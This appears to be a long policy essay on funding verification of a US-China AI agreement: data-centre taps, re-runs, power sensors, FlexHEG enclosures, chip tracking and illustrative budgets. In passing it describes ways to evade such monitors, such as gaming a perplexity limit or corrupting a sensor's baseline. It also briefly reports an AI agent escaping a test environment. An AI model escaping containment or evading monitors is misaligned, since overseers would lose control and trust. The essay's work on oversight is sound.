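| TamperSec | $461,000 | Tallinn |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 | Future of Life Institute |
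| Mila and the Center for AI Safety | $51,000 | Future of Life Institute |

The fund warned that some of these grants might fall through. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* confirms that the institute took part. Tallinn also gave the company Saturn Data $500,000 for FlexHEG prototypes that year, according to Longterm Wiki's *To support work on prototyping flexible hardware-enabled [chip] governors, or “FlexHEGs*.

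The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) asked for components that would typically start at readiness level 2 to 4 and reach level 6 or 7, with convincing prototypes within 12 months, and offered to pay more for faster work. Since the fund expected to make its awards by the end of 2024, the prototypes were due around the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari still put the complete FlexHEG at level 2 or 3. Some components may be further along, but $4.1 million and a year were evidently not enough for the whole device.

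The announcement also expressed hope that FlexHEGs would remove the need for chip registries and human inspections. Most designs since then have depended on both. Amodo's grant was for general support, so the company was free to change direction. Its main project is now a system of taps and re-runs.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, offered a second source of funding that was probably of similar size or larger. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* was open until June 2025, and Longview expected to award between $2 million and $10 million. It wanted designs that operators could add to existing chips or install through a firmware update within one to five years. Topics included location checks, bandwidth limits, enclosures, sensors that estimate what a chip is doing from its power use, and a new organisation to build FlexHEGs. Longview also offered to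 pay teams to attack existing security features and invited proposals to plan a larger programme on tamper resistance, like those run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

More funding may follow. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported that its author had recently recommended grants to organisations building the monitoring technology for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed US-China agreement, but it gave no amounts. The AI Futures Project said in *additional research for plan a* that it was considering "relatively significant monetary prizes" for follow-up research, including work on verification.

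Government money has reached the field in Europe, where a government-funded institute will attack Lucid Computing's equipment to test it, according to the start-up's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, written by the head of Amodo under the name tomsmilton, argues that Britain's AI Security Institute should join existing projects and then start its own. The article acknowledges that Amodo, which is based in Sheffield, would benefit.

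### What the builders have shown

| Builder | Shown working | Still in progress or only announced |
|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | A memory wipe on a Raspberry Pi; a bandwidth cap for one tray of chips | Taps and re-runs on a rack of H200s |
| Lucid Computing | A testbed of H100 servers in operation | Results from the attacks on it |
| TamperSec | No public attack results | Enclosures for AI hardware |
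| OpenMined | Tests of a Google model in which neither side saw the other's secrets | The same between rival states |
| Nvidia | Signed checks on recent chips; a private demonstration of location checks | A start date for location checks |
| AMD | Nothing public yet | Processors with a protective layer, due as samples in late 2027 |

Amodo's H200 pilot comes closest to the system described in Cankaya's overview. It combines network taps with DiFR's re-runs of a model's answers. A working rack would show that the parts work together on real AI chips, which nobody has yet shown in public, but not that they can withstand a state's attempts to defeat them.

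Lucid's testbed deals with attacks more directly. The institute writes its test plan without showing it to Lucid beforehand, and they agree before testing begins on how to publish the results, including failures. The attackers will try to replace a machine's firmware, forge signed statements, falsify power readings, smuggle data through the network and open the hardware. Lucid considers this separation of builder and attacker more important than any one device. The IAEA also requires it for new instruments.

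Lucid's targets are modest. It wants to estimate computing from power readings with an error of at most 10 per cent, which could leave the work of 1,000 chips unaccounted for on a cluster of 10,000 H100s. It also aims to detect chips moved without permission and network traffic above an approved limit, and to fix every serious security flaw the attackers find. A pass would be good evidence that the prototype could withstand an ordinary company, but weaker evidence that it could withstand a state, whose attackers might have more time and equipment than the institute.

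TamperSec is targeting both markets with enclosures that will protect private data and model weights as well as controls built into chips, according to a hiring notice posted on LessWrong by jonathan h. The company was looking for two engineers and someone to develop the business. Petrie and Aarne estimated that a basic tamper-evident enclosure would take 2 to 10 person-years to develop. If a person-year costs $200,000, TamperSec's 2024 grant would pay for a little over two, near the bottom of that range.

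Amodo published a status report on Plan A that grades 17 pieces of engineering the tap-and-re-run approach needs. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for the same approach, summarises the grades as four active, six not started and seven not on track, with memory wipes "uncertain". These add up to 18, so one of the counts must be wrong. The active work includes methods for re-running inference and for coping with rounding. Work on new types of tap has not started. The security of the auditing computers and the defences against hidden signals are not on track.

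*Fides* shows which parts of the work volunteers can do. It passes its own 108 tests and covers seven of the 17 pieces fairly directly, but it uses simulated records of chip activity and has never been connected to a data centre. Six other pieces, such as installing taps and guarding the site, are entirely physical. They need equipment and access to a building, so a programmer's spare time isn't enough.

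### The Berkeley workshop and what followed

In spring 2026 the Future of Life Institute invited about 40 people from companies, universities, think tanks and non-profits to Berkeley, California, to plan the work together. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that they mostly agreed the first product should be monitoring devices added to existing data centres, with separate auditing computers to check the records.

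The group expected small demonstrations with ordinary parts to be reasonably representative of treaty equipment. A tap, for example, could use either a programmable network card, which is easier to experiment with, or a reconfigurable chip, which is easier to secure. They also found a possible conflict with the network encryption rules in Security Level 5, a proposed standard for protecting AI models against the most capable states. An inspector can't re-run a request that is still encrypted, so the prover would have to supply a readable copy and show that it matches what the tap recorded. The group discussed ways around this problem.

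Cankaya describes the field as tiny and short of people and money. The people it needs include network engineers, cryptographers, specialists in high-speed trading hardware, sales staff and arms control veterans. For comparison, Scher and Thiergart's "Medium" rating allows for up to 200 experts working for a year. The workshop had about a fifth as many people, not all of them engineers, for a system with many unfinished parts.

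The same names also appear at several institutions. RAND published the framework by Baker and colleagues. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published studies by Scher and hosts Cankaya's system overview. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the broad survey by Harack and colleagues and, in April 2026, the tap design by Cankaya and colleagues. Endorsements of the same design on two institutes' websites may therefore come from the same author. AVERI, which helped run the Gemini tests, works on the separate problem of auditing finished models.

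Since the workshop, Cankaya's overview has set out the agreed approach in detail. Amodo is building its pilot, and Lucid's testbed is running. On 28 July 2026, according to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. This was a request for public money and effort, made in part by the companies most likely to face inspections.

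Chinese participation has changed less. The workshop's participants thought AI safety research in mainland China was growing from a small base, but a community working on treaty verification was "essentially nonexistent". They were unsure whether Chinese companies worried less about AI or just said less in public. Grant rules are another obstacle. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund could pay companies and individuals only in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Charities elsewhere could apply, but might face stricter conditions.

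The best sign of change is the paper by Shih and colleagues, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026. Its twelve Chinese and Western authors compare verification through oversight, through proofs and through infrastructure, and say that practical arrangements will require testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry. The paper shows that researchers from both sides can agree on how to describe the problem, though they have not yet built a device together.

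### Small sums beside the cost of a data centre

The FlexHEG round, the Saturn Data grant and Longview's expected awards total between $6.6 million and $14.6 million. The true total is probably higher, because this excludes grants without published amounts, government money and chipmakers' own spending. At 2025 prices, $14.6 million would buy about 470 H100s, roughly 0.5 per cent of the chips in a 100,000-chip data centre. Project Vela's seismology programme spent nearly three times that amount in an average year of the 1960s, by the higher of two counts and before adjusting for inflation.

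Installing the equipment would cost far more than the research has. Cankaya's ideal is for monitoring to cost 1 per cent as much as the hardware. Even at that rate, monitoring a data centre with $3 billion worth of chips would cost $30 million, about twice the published research funding for the whole field.

Applying the same 1 per cent to all 20.2 million leading AI chips gives a rough global figure of $6.3 billion, since the chips would be worth about $630 billion if each cost as much as an H100. In a podcast summary, Rodriguez and Cox similarly put the initial verification hardware for Plan A at single-digit billions of dollars. Private donors could plausibly pay for prototypes, but an installation on that scale would need government funding, or rules that make data centre owners pay.

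### What customers will pay for

Companies already have reasons to buy parts of a verification system. Longview noted, for example, that AI developers were hiring hardware security staff to protect their models. But few commercial buyers need equipment that is secure against the data centre's owner, which an agreement would require.

| Need | Who might pay without an agreement | What an agreement would add |
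|---|---|---|
| Checking which model gave an answer | Cloud customers | Keeping the request and the answer secret from the inspector |
| Locating chips | Exporters and chipmakers | Keys that a state can't extract |
| Stopping stolen weights from leaving | AI developers | A limit that the developer can't remove |
| Enclosures | Owners of valuable models | Resistance to the owner |
| Memory wipes | Few buyers | Proof for someone who distrusts the machine |
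| Auditing computers | Few buyers | Equipment that two rival governments both accept |

A cloud company that wants to clear its own server's memory can erase it and trust the result. Amodo's timed test is needed only by someone who suspects the owner of keeping a hidden copy, and it does not yet work for the memory in network switches. The market for the test is therefore mainly governments, perhaps along with a few companies that want to prove to one another that they have deleted something.

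The same is true of testing against attacks by a state. A company that sells to ordinary customers only needs to know whether criminals can break its product. Donors have offered to fund attackers, and one government is already paying some, but a year's work by a national laboratory would probably need public money.

Governments could also help, at almost no cost, by telling the builders what they want to verify. A tool that shows a cluster is only answering requests may be useless for checking that a training run followed an agreed recipe. Amodo lists both as possible goals, along with confirming that a cluster runs a particular approved model, and asks companies and governments which matter most. Until they answer, each team has to guess which rule its prototype will be used to enforce.

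## How researchers disagree about what to fund first

Researchers' spending plans differ depending on which rules they guess governments will want. They mostly agree about what works today, but disagree about how long the field has before an agreement, what governments will let inspectors see, and whether a sealed case can keep a state out.

### One retrofit design or lasting limits in hardware

Cankaya argues that a field on a tight schedule has to make "strategic bets" instead of keeping every option open, and that clear goals would also help it hire and raise money. Cankaya bets on taps and auditing computers that fit existing data centres, and has given up on a chip that both rivals would trust, because new AI chips take years to arrive and nobody can yet prove that an advanced chip contains no sabotage. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of the idea, bases this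 approach on the judgement that adversaries can agree to physical inspection but probably not to shared chips.

FlexHEGs could keep a limit on training in force even after a state expels the inspectors. The state could unplug taps and start training, but a FlexHEG's secure processor would sit in an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that owners could choose which claims to prove, with enforcement as an option, so the same device could serve several agreements.

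It also concedes that early versions may have to compromise on security and support only simpler rules. That weakens the case for funding FlexHEGs first, because a state leaving an agreement can attack the enclosure openly, and only the strongest version would stop the attack.

### Inspectors first

Scher and Thiergart would start with access for inspectors, who can often do jobs for which the technology is still years away, but they also want research on that technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) goes further and argues that a slowdown needs no new technology.

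Under a proposal called Whole-Lab Inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, but not change anything. Most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, according to AI Frontiers, so handing over the data would be simple. Inspectors could use AI agents to search it and then question staff about anything suspicious.

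This approach works best for rules that are hard to verify with hardware. To enforce a ban on AI systems running their own research, for example, inspectors could review the jobs that use the most computing, limit how long agents work without supervision, and check which abilities a training dataset was meant to improve. AI Frontiers expects such inspections to support many years of slowdown, during which the two countries could develop better technology. On this view, funders could delay most of the research spending.

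### The chips nobody is watching

Koopmanschap and Barten think the field has neglected hidden chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, they compare eight proposals for AI agreements and find 15 kinds of measure for keeping monitored chips within the rules, 11 for bringing new chips under control, and eight for finding hidden chips. Two of the proposals include no measures for finding hidden chips.

These counts are of proposals, so they are a poor guide to spending. Neglect alone doesn't justify more money either. Searches get harder as an agreement's computing limit falls, so a funder who expects a low limit would get little from better satellite analysis.

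Tracking new chips is a better investment. If computing power keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, as it has recently, each year without tracking will more than double the amount that inspectors may later have to trace. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking, so the two pairs of authors largely agree on what to fund.

### Six layers and the research each one needs

Baker and colleagues would build several systems at once. Drawing on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

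| Layer | Main attraction | Main weakness | Research problems listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The most direct view of the work | Untrusted suppliers; old chips may need replacing | Checking code that may be disguised; comparing a finished chip with its design; open designs for security features; getting chipmakers to adopt them |
| Network taps | Can go onto existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip | Showing from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work; making the taps; small clusters that both sides can guard |
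| Power and other physical sensors, with re-runs | Can go onto existing chips | Needs separate trusted computers for the analysis | Catching code and data designed to fool a partial re-run; predicting how fast a job should run and how much power it should use; making the sensors; tamper-proof server enclosures |
| Whistleblowers | Simple, with precedents | Accomplices may be few and loyal | None listed |
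| Interviews | Simple, with precedents | Accomplices may lie well | None listed |
| National intelligence | One state can act alone | Hard for others to check | None listed |

Baker and colleagues listed only unclassified research, so the blanks in the last three rows don't mean that those layers are finished. They expect the first three layers to be open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress, and say the other three could provide some assurance with little preparation. They also ask for funding, pilot programmes and attack tests that would benefit several layers.

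FlexHEGs count as a kind of network tap in this scheme because they check the data that chips exchange, so some work on traffic analysis could serve both Cankaya's design and its main rival.

### How soon an agreement comes

If governments wanted an agreement within a year, new devices would arrive too late, so money for registries, inspection procedures and practice visits would do the most good. David (in Somerville) (2026) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that the technical tools would allow them to reopen. Taps and re-runs would therefore be useful even if they were not ready when an agreement began.

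*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests gaining time with simple measures, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes or re-running enough output to close nearly all hidden channels. Its author thinks these might take about a year to introduce, and that developers would then need at least another year to find ways around them, unless AI greatly sped up their research. That would give researchers about two years to build something better. The estimate looks optimistic for memory wipes, which took far longer than a few minutes in Amodo Design's tests.

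With two to four years to prepare, retrofits become the top funding priority. With more than about five years, secure chips could make up most of the world's computing, and today's taps might be out of date. Open chip designs would then deserve more of the money. Cankaya rules them out because they would take too long, and that objection would no longer apply, though the worry about sabotage in the factory would remain.

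### Whether it limits training or uses

Verifying a ban on large training runs takes much less information than verifying a ban on using AI for fraud. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used an external coil to record 23.4 hours of the current flowing into an AI chip. Software that had learned only what idling and inference look like flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches of recording in which the chip was training. This held for five ways of disguising the training. When training alternated with inference, the software caught all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds.

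This result is much better than the earlier calculation, which found that a power meter could miss more work than a machine can normally do. The two results are consistent because the calculation allowed for any possible disguise, while Kimpson tested five. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Even so, if an agreement only had to stop training at declared sites, sensors and bandwidth caps would be the cheapest to develop further.

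Cankaya argues that totals, such as the operations in a training run or the share of computing spent on inference, reveal too little about most of the rules that governments might want. They would be little help with an approved list of models, or with a requirement that AI systems keep their written reasoning readable to people. Checking that requirement takes a record of each piece of work, so on this view taps and auditing computers should be funded first.

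An agreement that allowed some training under a limit would change the priorities again. Exact re-runs of training would become the most urgent problem, and they are among the least developed parts of the field. Lui notes that the AI 2040 plan recommends verifying inference-only data centres first and training later. That order makes sense if the first agreement is a pause, but it leaves the hardest work until last if governments insist on continuing some training.

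### How much access states will grant

AI Frontiers accepts that inspectors would learn trade secrets but argues that this would change little, because staff already take secrets with them when they move between companies, and spies and hackers can steal most of the rest. If governments accepted this argument, tools for protecting secrets would become the lowest funding priority. Funders would instead pay to recruit and train inspectors and to build software for searching company records.

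There are several reasons to doubt that governments would agree, or that it would be enough:

- A state may put up with some spying and still refuse to open its best companies to a rival. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that competition limits what states and companies will reveal, and recommends computing methods that release only an agreed result.
- The inspectors would depend heavily on the company's own records. A government working with the company could run a secret project elsewhere, and about a million AI chips might be missing from the sales records.
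- Each country's inspectors would take home the other's best training methods. Those methods would reduce the computing that a hidden site needs, so the inspections could make undetected cheating easier.
- The agreement might cover armed forces and intelligence agencies. Harack and colleagues assume that it could, and look for methods that would work there too.

Some Chinese researchers also favour technical evidence. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, supports tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and notes that cryptography can prove such facts to outsiders without revealing the model. The article suggests that this research could have an audience outside the United States, though it is one scholar's view and not Beijing's negotiating position.

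Taps, auditing computers and proofs become the priority if inspectors can enter buildings but can't read anyone's data. If inspectors can't enter at all, most of that equipment is useless, because nobody can confirm that it is connected properly. Chip tracking and national intelligence would then be the best remaining investments.

### Whether a sealed case can hold

If tamper-proof enclosures turned out to be impossible, FlexHEGs would lose their main advantage, but Cankaya's design would lose little because it already assumes guards and cameras. If an enclosure could withstand tampering by a state, governments would need fewer guards, and limits set under an agreement could keep working after it collapsed. That would justify moving a lot of money from taps to FlexHEGs.

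Funders should therefore have the best available enclosures tested by attack before they commit large sums to either side's approach. The test would cost far less than a complete FlexHEG, and if the enclosures clearly failed, the funder would save the rest of the money.

### Layers that fail together

Funding everything sounds like a sensible answer to so much uncertainty. Whether it works depends partly on how the layers fail. Suppose that each of three layers misses a violation one time in five. If their failures are independent, all three miss it with probability

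0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent.

Now suppose that all three send their evidence to the same auditing computers, and that there is a one in ten chance that the prover has secretly taken control of those computers. The chance of missing the violation becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³ = 0.107, or 10.7 per cent.

A fourth layer that used the same computers would reduce this only to 10.1 per cent, while halving the chance that the prover controls the computers would reduce it to 5.8 per cent. In this example, a funder would achieve far more by securing the shared computers than by adding another layer.

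*Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls its six layers "largely independent", but the problems it lists show some overlap. Taps and sensors both need trusted computers for analysis, and chips and sensors both need protection against tampering. Whistleblowers, interviews and much intelligence work depend on somebody who knows about the violation, so a small, loyal team could defeat all of them together. The six layers may therefore provide closer to three or four separate chances of detection.

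The current sensor has a similar problem because it has to learn from a recording of permitted work, which Kimpson found can go wrong in two ways. If the recording leaves out idle time, the monitor sounds an alarm almost constantly while the chip is idle, and everybody notices. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and later miss it without any sign of trouble. Inspectors could use taps and re-runs to confirm that the recording was honest, but anyone who had defeated the taps and re-runs could then corrupt the sensor too.

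### A field of a few hundred people at most

The other objection to funding everything is that there may not be enough people to do the work. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss confidential computing, zero-knowledge proofs, re-runs, sensors and formal verification. An equal split would put about 20 people on each subject, although attendance is only a rough guide to the size of a field.

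Amodo is building a version of the tap-and-re-run system, but it also wants many more teams to design their own systems, each for a particular claim, a goal it calls "radical optionality". This conflicts only partly with Cankaya's warning against hedging. Cryptographers can't easily switch to optical engineering, so cancelling work on proofs would not produce many more people to build taps. But teams do compete for money, racks of recent AI chips and skilled attackers, so a shared plan would have to ration those.

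In their US-Chinese paper, Shih and colleagues treat oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complements and don't argue that any one is best. They first turn an agreement's aims into concrete claims that somebody can check, then discuss how each approach could check them.

Funders could also choose projects by whether the United States and China would both trust the research. Engineers from the two countries can test a tap together using ordinary parts and a public model, and each side can write its own program to check a proof. Joint work on enclosures is harder because makers of secure cases usually keep their defences secret, and joint work on advanced chips would run into export controls. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes develop the technical skills together. If that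 happens, projects that both sides can work on should become higher priorities.

### An illustration with $20 million

Suppose a funder has $20 million to spend over two years, enough for 50 people at $200,000 per person-year. Suppose also that each kind of work needs a minimum sum before it produces anything usable. The minimums below are invented, although the one for enclosures matches the ten person-years at the top of Petrie and Aarne's range.

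The first plan assumes that governments will agree within two years to stop large training runs, and will let inspectors live on site. The second assumes an agreement in five years with an approved list of models, and inspectors who can enter buildings but can't see secrets. All figures are in millions of dollars:

| Work | Minimum | Early halt, open access | Later approved list, limited access |
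|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and tracking | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Inspection procedures and trials | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Bandwidth caps and current sensors | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Taps and auditing computers | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Tamper-evident enclosures | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Proofs of inference | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside attack teams | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **23** | **20** | **20** |

Neither plan funds proofs, because AI companies already have commercial reasons to pay for them. A funder who expects those companies to lose interest should fund proofs.

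An equal split would give each of the seven lines of work about $2.9 million. Only inspection procedures and enclosures would reach their minimum, so the funder would get neither a registry nor a working tap. This makes an equal split the worst of the three choices here, though that depends on the minimums. If every line could make useful progress with $1 million, an equal split would look much better.

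The two plans also fail differently if the agreement comes earlier or later than expected. If the funder prepares for an early halt and the agreement comes in five years, there will be no taps at the end of the second year, and the remaining three years would be just enough to build them if the stages overlapped and new money arrived. If the funder prepares for a later agreement and governments want one early, the taps won't be ready. The registry and inspection procedures could still support a shutdown, but without bandwidth caps, governments might have to switch off chips that could have kept serving customers.

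If taps and auditing computers cost $12 million instead of $7 million, the second plan's budget could still cover them, but only by dropping the enclosures and cutting the attack teams to their minimum. Guards would then have to protect all the equipment.

Both plans spend at least $3 million on the registry, $2 million on inspection procedures and $3 million on attack teams. A funder could commit that $8 million immediately, whichever agreement seems more likely. It could then decide on the other $12 million when governments say which rules they want or when the first attack results are available.

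## Whether to build verification before there is an agreement

A funder who commits that first $8 million would be paying for work that no government has promised to use. The United States and China have started talking about AI, and the largest companies now discuss limits in public, but none of these discussions has produced a plan for checking data centres.

### What governments and companies have offered so far

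At their September 2026 summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American text doesn't define an incident. According to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, the proposal before the summit was a notification system for incidents that threaten national security. Each government would learn what the other chose to report, but neither announcement gives it a right to check those reports or to look for incidents the other didn't report.

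After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details. China said in its account of the meeting that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That last promise would be unusually hard to verify, because taps and re-runs might show that a model recommended a target, but not whether an officer thought about the recommendation before approving it.

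The White House has also set a limit on the talks. Michael Kratsios, who directs its science office, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A two-country inspection agreement wouldn't need a global body, but it would still put Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

In July, 1,224 employees of AI developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted preparation and were not yet calling for a slowdown. A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on AI companies to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify.

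Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more specific proposal on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Companies would promise not to cross common limits, based partly on how well their models predict text, until they could understand and monitor the models better. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), the companies would also agree on ways to check each other's safety claims. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed shared limits but didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

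So the companies' proposals allow for verification without providing it. It is still worth asking how inspectors could check a limit on perplexity, the measure that Pachocki prefers. If a model gives the correct next piece of text a probability *p*, its loss on that piece is −log *p*, and its perplexity is the exponential of its average loss. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. (GPT-3.5 scored roughly 0.99 and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8, according to Stanciuc. Perplexity can't be less than 1, so these are evidently losses.)

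Testing one model would be fairly easy. Inspectors could run it on text it had never seen and report only whether it passed, much as outside evaluators tested Gemini without seeing its weights. This would also address Pachocki's worry that publishing the scores shows competitors where OpenAI stands.

A company could evade a limit on loss by submitting last year's model, so inspectors would also have to account for the rest of its computing. The company could also add a step that flattens the model's probabilities, which raises the measured loss, and remove it after the test. Kaplan considers the measure easy to game and objects that it ignores reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which is also the kind of training that bandwidth caps are worst at preventing.

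### The case for starting now

Taps, auditing computers and enclosures would take roughly two and a half to three and a half years to design, test against attacks, manufacture and try out. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, one of the July signatories whom thezvi quotes, wrote that many experts think AI could begin improving itself explosively within two years. If governments started work with only two years' warning, the equipment would arrive six to eighteen months late. Wolfe wants to build it now and accepts that "maybe we never need to use it".

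Finishing verification devices late would be expensive, because the easiest agreement to verify without them is a shutdown. If the world's leading AI chips are worth about $630 billion and last five years, leaving them idle for a month wastes about $10.5 billion. If finished devices would end a shutdown one month sooner, and there is only a 1 per cent chance that governments will ever order one, the expected saving is still $105 million, about seven times the upper estimate of the field's published funding.

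This calculation is crude because it leaves out the services people would lose and assumes that the devices work. It gives much less support to installing equipment in advance, which would cost perhaps $6.3 billion. The expected saving would be about $1.3 billion, even if advance installation saved a whole year of shutdown. On these numbers, development is worth paying for now, but installation should wait until an agreement looks much more likely.

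Better tools also give negotiators more options. With today's tools, they could verify a shutdown or a cap on chips. Working taps would let them consider a list of approved models, which would burden both countries far less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that the shortage of verification is already leading to lower safety standards and blunt policies, because each government fears falling behind if it regulates.

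Some of the equipment would be useful without a treaty. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment. Its rivals had little evidence of the pause beyond OpenAI's own statement. They might have been more willing to match it if they could have confirmed it, and equipment for that purpose would only have to resist cheating by a company. Participants in the Berkeley workshop suggested other uses, such as safeguards against governments that use AI to identify protesters, and making foreign computing safe enough for critical infrastructure. Customers for these uses are unlikely to pay for equipment that can resist a state, so they would cover only part of the cost of equipment for a treaty.

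### Objections to starting now

The most serious objection is that a system for monitoring computers can also be used to monitor people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts that careless verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power. In Cankaya's design, foreign inspectors see only hashes and verdicts, which protects customers from them. But the company has to keep the actual traffic, possibly for years, and its own government could order a search for critics without the inspectors knowing. Companies already keep some records, so this danger is not entirely new. Deleting the traffic sooner would reduce it, but inspectors could then no longer screen old records with better software.

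Monitoring equipment also creates new security risks. An auditing computer that can read a model's weights is an attractive target for attackers, and each cable tap is another device that somebody might have sabotaged. These risks are a strong reason not to install untested equipment in working data centres, but they matter little for a prototype that runs a public model on invented requests.

A verification tool that only seems to work may be worse than none, because a government that trusts it will keep its own promises while its rival cheats. Starting early leaves more time to test whether the tool can be defeated. Equipment finished in a hurry during a crisis would be more dangerous, because officials would badly want to believe in it. But officials can want that at any time, as the White House's verdict on CORRTEX in 1988 suggests, so funders should publish the criteria for passing before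 each test.

Verification features built into American chips may drive away foreign buyers. If customers believe that Washington can switch off their chips, they will look for other suppliers, and inspectors may end up with fewer chips that they can monitor. Nvidia already worries that location checks will make customers trust it less. A read-only device that both sides have examined can't switch anything off, so it raises this concern much less, but customers may not believe the device is read-only until somebody they trust has taken it apart.

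Money spent on verification could instead have gone to making AI systems safe. So far the sums are small, and a specialist in optical cables would probably not otherwise be doing alignment research. Skilled attackers and policy staff are more likely to be able to do either. The two kinds of work may also help each other. A commenter quoted by thezvi used to think slowing down was pointless, but now believes an extra six months might be decisive because AI agents have made the best safety researchers so much faster. A pause can provide those months only if governments can agree on one.

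Publishing designs early gives a cheat more time to practise evading them. But cryptographers generally assume that an opponent will learn everything about a system except its keys, and in an arms control agreement the opponent is entitled to the design anyway. Inspectors can still keep secret which records they will pick and when they will visit. The search for hidden data centres, however, works partly because the builders don't know what gives them away. Researchers should therefore publish designs for taps but think harder before publishing the exact size below which a site can't be detected.

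Others doubt that the new equipment is necessary. AI Frontiers argues that ordinary inspection could already make unapproved training extremely difficult to hide, so the obstacle is political. In *America First*, mtslive asks whether the United States could control the pace of AI development alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. If so, the first task would be to verify what American companies do, which is much easier than inspecting a rival state. But this would work only while the United States kept its lead, which a pause would use up.

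### Whether verification makes an agreement more likely

Participants in Berkeley disagreed about whether to build verification before there is an agreement. Some argued that people who think the AI race is reckless but want to continue it mostly justify this by saying the other side would cheat, and that verification directly addresses this concern. Others replied that governments currently think the benefits of going faster outweigh the risks, and that a way to check an agreement would not by itself change their minds.

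A simple calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose that a government would gain *R* from an agreement that everyone kept, compared with continuing to race, and would lose *L* if its rival cheated successfully. If *c* is the chance of that, signing is worthwhile when

(1 − *c*) × *R* > *c* × *L*.

If *L* is three times *R*, the government should sign only if *c* is below 25 per cent. Verification that cut *c* from 40 to 10 per cent would therefore change its decision. But if the government would rather race than have even a perfectly kept agreement, *R* is negative and no verification could justify signing. Better verification tools can raise *R* a little by making milder agreements possible, but they can't do much to change the decision of a government that sees no danger.

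It is hard to tell which case applies now. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials were discussing guardrails in September while Trump publicly rejected them. By November, Trump supported some guardrails, and Bessent had described one point of agreement, on keeping humans involved in military decisions.

Past treaties offer evidence both for and against building verification early. The methods for the INF Treaty existed before negotiators asked for them, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits the joint nuclear test measurements of 1988 with helping to advance arms control. But the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force despite a working monitoring network, and governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention without any formal means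 of verification. These cases suggest that verification is not enough to produce an agreement and is not always necessary for one.

The 1988 case is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the United States and the Soviet Union had already decided to work on their nuclear test limits when they ran the experiment. The technical work was therefore partly a result of political decisions. The evidence supports building verification early so that it is ready if an opportunity for agreement arises suddenly, but not promising a donor that a better network tap will create that opportunity.

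### What is safe to build if no agreement comes

Since an agreement may never come, it matters what each piece of equipment would do in a world without one:

| Work | Use without an agreement | Main risk | When to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public attack tests | Repairing commercial products | Criminals use a flaw before the maker fixes it | Now |
| Re-runs and proofs | Customers check which model answered | Errors in the checking software | Now |
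| Power sensors | Finding faults | Readings reveal a little about the work | Now, at volunteers' sites |
| Chip registry | Enforcing export rules | A list of targets for thieves or saboteurs | Now, with locations kept confidential |
| Taps and auditing computers | Confirming companies' promises | Stolen weights; searches of private messages | Prototypes now, live traffic after attack tests |
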